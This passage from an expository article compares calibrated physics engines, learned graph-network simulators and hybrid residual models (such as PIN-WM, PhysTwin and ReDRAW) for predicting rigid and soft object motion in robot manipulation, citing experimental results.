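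Li and colleagues checked the estimates one parameter at a time, with the others fixed at their true values. PIN-WM estimated the friction in the pushing task as 0.0305 (the true value was 0.03), but it estimated the mass as 0.76 kg instead of 1 kg. Mass mattered little for control, and the video contained little information about it because the pusher moves a set distance whatever the object weighs and, as with the puck, the slide afterwards doesn't depend on mass.

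On a real robot, PIN-WM's controller pushed a T-shaped block to its target in 75% of 20 trials and flipped a mug in 65%. The success rates with the engine fitted by black-box search were 40% and 10%. On slippery glass, success at pushing the block fell to 45% with PIN-WM and 5% with the fitted engine. Li and colleagues left Dreamer out of the real tests because it needs too much data, so they provide no direct hardware comparison with learned world models.

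The method also depends on an accurate object shape. Random shape errors of about 3% of the object's size raised the error from 1.7 to 2.9 cm for a push and from 1.4 to 7.7 cm for a flip.

### When the contact equations are wrong

Physics engines are most likely to have the wrong equations for collisions. Suppose a cube keeps half its speed when it hits a table at 1 m/s, but only 30% at 2 m/s. It rebounds to 1.3 cm after the first impact and 1.8 cm after the second. An engine with one bounce coefficient might be calibrated to 0.4, which gives 0.8 cm and 3.3 cm, and no single value fits both impacts. Real engines have more contact settings, but they have the same problem. Fitted versions of Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet reproduce a tossed cube's impacts well when it barely bounces, but not when it bounces more.

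A graph network can learn to predict collisions without assuming a contact formula, although researchers had often argued that networks would fail at this because they are continuous functions and a collision changes velocity almost instantly. Allen, Guevara and colleagues tested that claim in *Graph network simulators can learn discontinuous, rigid contact dynamics* (2023), using simulated data and real recordings of cube tosses. A general-purpose graph network with no special treatment of contact predicted the real tosses more accurately than highly engineered robotics simulators, even when trained on only 8 to 16 recordings.

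*Scaling Face Interaction Graph Networks to Real World Scenes* (2024) concludes more broadly that learned simulators trained on reasonably few real recordings can beat system identification with an engine. That is good evidence that misspecification can matter more than a shortage of data. It does not show that a network can cope with changed physics, because learning how one cube bounces on one table gives it no information about a heavier cube or a softer table. The paper also found that a network trained on perfect simulated shapes could handle the imperfect ones reconstructed from camera images.

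In *Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator*, Huang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking with even less real data. They recorded one 3D-printed cube sliding into another, and used three recordings of about 20 frames each for fitting and 14 for testing. Fitting MuJoCo's friction and contact settings with a black-box search reduced its trajectory error on the test recordings from 1.14 to 0.73. They attribute the remaining error to contact behaviour that MuJoCo's equations do not capture.

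They then trained one graph network on the three real recordings, rotated to make 3,000 copies, and another on 3,000 simulations from the fitted MuJoCo with varied starting conditions. The second network was more accurate on the real test recordings, because rotating a collision does not show what happens at a different impact angle or speed. It was about as accurate as the fitted MuJoCo, and slightly better on position.

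That slight advantage probably doesn't reflect better physics, since everything the network learned about collisions came from MuJoCo. The network's benefit is that it provides gradients, which standard MuJoCo does not. Huang and colleagues used them to find the push that makes a cube stop at a target after a collision. The network also clearly beat Brax, a differentiable engine fitted to the same three recordings. Huang and colleagues name the method's dependence on a fitted engine as its main limitation.

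The experiments use different motions and networks, so they don't show exactly how many recordings a network needs. Together, they suggest that a fitted engine is the better choice with about three recordings of rigid contact, and that a network can outperform it with about ten.

### Soft objects and models made of springs

For ropes, cloth and stuffed animals, even the choice of equations is uncertain. Jiang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *PhysTwin*, chose a simple model with a great many adjustable parameters. It represents an object as points joined by springs, so that points i and j pull on each other with a force

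k_ij(‖x_j − x_i‖ − l_ij)

where k_ij is the spring's stiffness and l_ij is its length at rest. A damping term opposes their relative motion.

Three depth cameras record a person handling the object once, and a generative model fills in the parts of the surface that the cameras missed. A black-box search then chooses one stiffness for the whole object and how densely springs connect the object's points. After that, gradients through a differentiable simulator are used to adjust each spring separately, and an object can have tens of thousands of them.

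A stuffed animal does not contain springs, so the equations are wrong in detail, but with so many stiffnesses the model can imitate a wide range of materials. Having so many also makes them harder to identify from a recording. If the person lifts a toy by one arm, the springs in its legs barely stretch, so the recording provides little information about their stiffness. A forecast of someone pulling a leg then depends largely on the single stiffness from the first stage.

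Jiang and colleagues argue that learned simulators need many training samples and often work only in particular environments with small motions. They report that PhysTwin beat competing methods at forecasting and at simulating new interactions. However, AdaptiGraph, a learned model, was slightly more accurate than a fitted physics simulator on real objects. It was first trained on simulated objects, whereas PhysTwin needs no earlier training on other objects.

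### Learning only the correction

A hybrid keeps the simulator and trains a network to predict only the simulator's errors. In the earlier puck example, air drag slows the puck at 1.96v m/s², but the engineer's fitted friction law gives a constant 0.98 m/s², so the network has to learn a correction of 1.96v − 0.98. Suppose the training slides all start at 1 m/s or less, and above that speed the network's output stays at 0.98. For a launch at 2 m/s, the corrected model predicts a slide of 1.28 m, compared with a true distance of 1.02 m and the uncorrected law's prediction of 2.04 m. The correction removes most of the error even outside its training range, but a network with more erratic output there could do worse.

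Such corrections usually need a compact list of positions and velocities. Lanier, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals*, extended the idea to images by correcting a world model's latent state. Their system, ReDRAW, first trains a model similar to Dreamer on plentiful simulated data, with an extra agent that seeks out unfamiliar situations so that the data cover many kinds of motion. The latent state is a set of categories, and the model f outputs a score for every option in each category. After training, the program freezes f and trains a small network δ on real recordings. The corrected prediction is

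σ_t = softmax(f(z_{t−1}, σ_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) + δ(z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}))

where z is the latent state, a is the action, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities σ. Training makes these probabilities match what the frozen encoder outputs for the next real frame. Because the meaning of the latent state does not change, the program can reuse the reward predictor from simulation and needs no reward labels from the real robot.

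Lanier and colleagues prefer ReDRAW to adjusting a simulator's parameters because sometimes no setting of the parameters brings the simulator close to the real environment. They tested ReDRAW on four simulated control tasks with altered dynamics, and on a small wheeled robot that follows a lane using its camera. The robot needed 10,000 steps of real data, or about 17 minutes of driving. With small amounts of data, ReDRAW did better than traditional transfer methods and did not overfit.

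ReDRAW's correction δ has no input for a hidden parameter, so it represents only one target environment. A robot whose load changed would need a new recording and another round of training. ReDRAW also assumes that the agent can observe the full state, so Lanier and colleagues add velocities to the images. ReDRAW therefore does not infer a hidden mass from a short clip, though δ could in principle take a context vector as an extra input.

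Another kind of hybrid uses a learned model only for the part of the physics that engineers trust least. *Learning Differentiable Tensegrity Dynamics using Graph Neural Networks* (2024) models a robot made of rods and cables, using known equations for the motors and passive forces and a graph network for contact with the ground. This suits robots with predictable cables but unpredictable ground contact.

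### When each approach has won

Fitted engines have outperformed learned models when their equations were nearly right and data from the scene were scarce. They halved the learned model's error on the simulated arm, and PIN-WM, fitted to a single push, outperformed a world model trained on 100 recordings. Networks trained directly on real motion have done better when the contact equations were the main source of error and about ten recordings of the same object were available.

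In these experiments, networks that infer a context vector were no more accurate than a well-matched engine. They were faster, though, and more accurate than an engine method whose motor formula was too simple. They suit a robot that meets many different objects and must compare options within milliseconds, if training covered the kinds of variation it will encounter. Learned corrections suit a single robot or environment that stays the same long enough to justify several minutes of recording.

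The two approaches can also be combined. A network's estimate could be a good starting point for an engine's search, and Huang and colleagues showed that a fitted engine can generate training data for a network. An engineer could use the network to screen hundreds of candidate actions and the engine to check the best few.

The most informative comparison would be to calibrate an engine and a context-inferring network on the same recording of a real robot, then test both with loads or friction well outside the network's training range. None of these studies did this. Gu and Yan had the arm, the network and the engines, but compared the engines with the network only in simulation.
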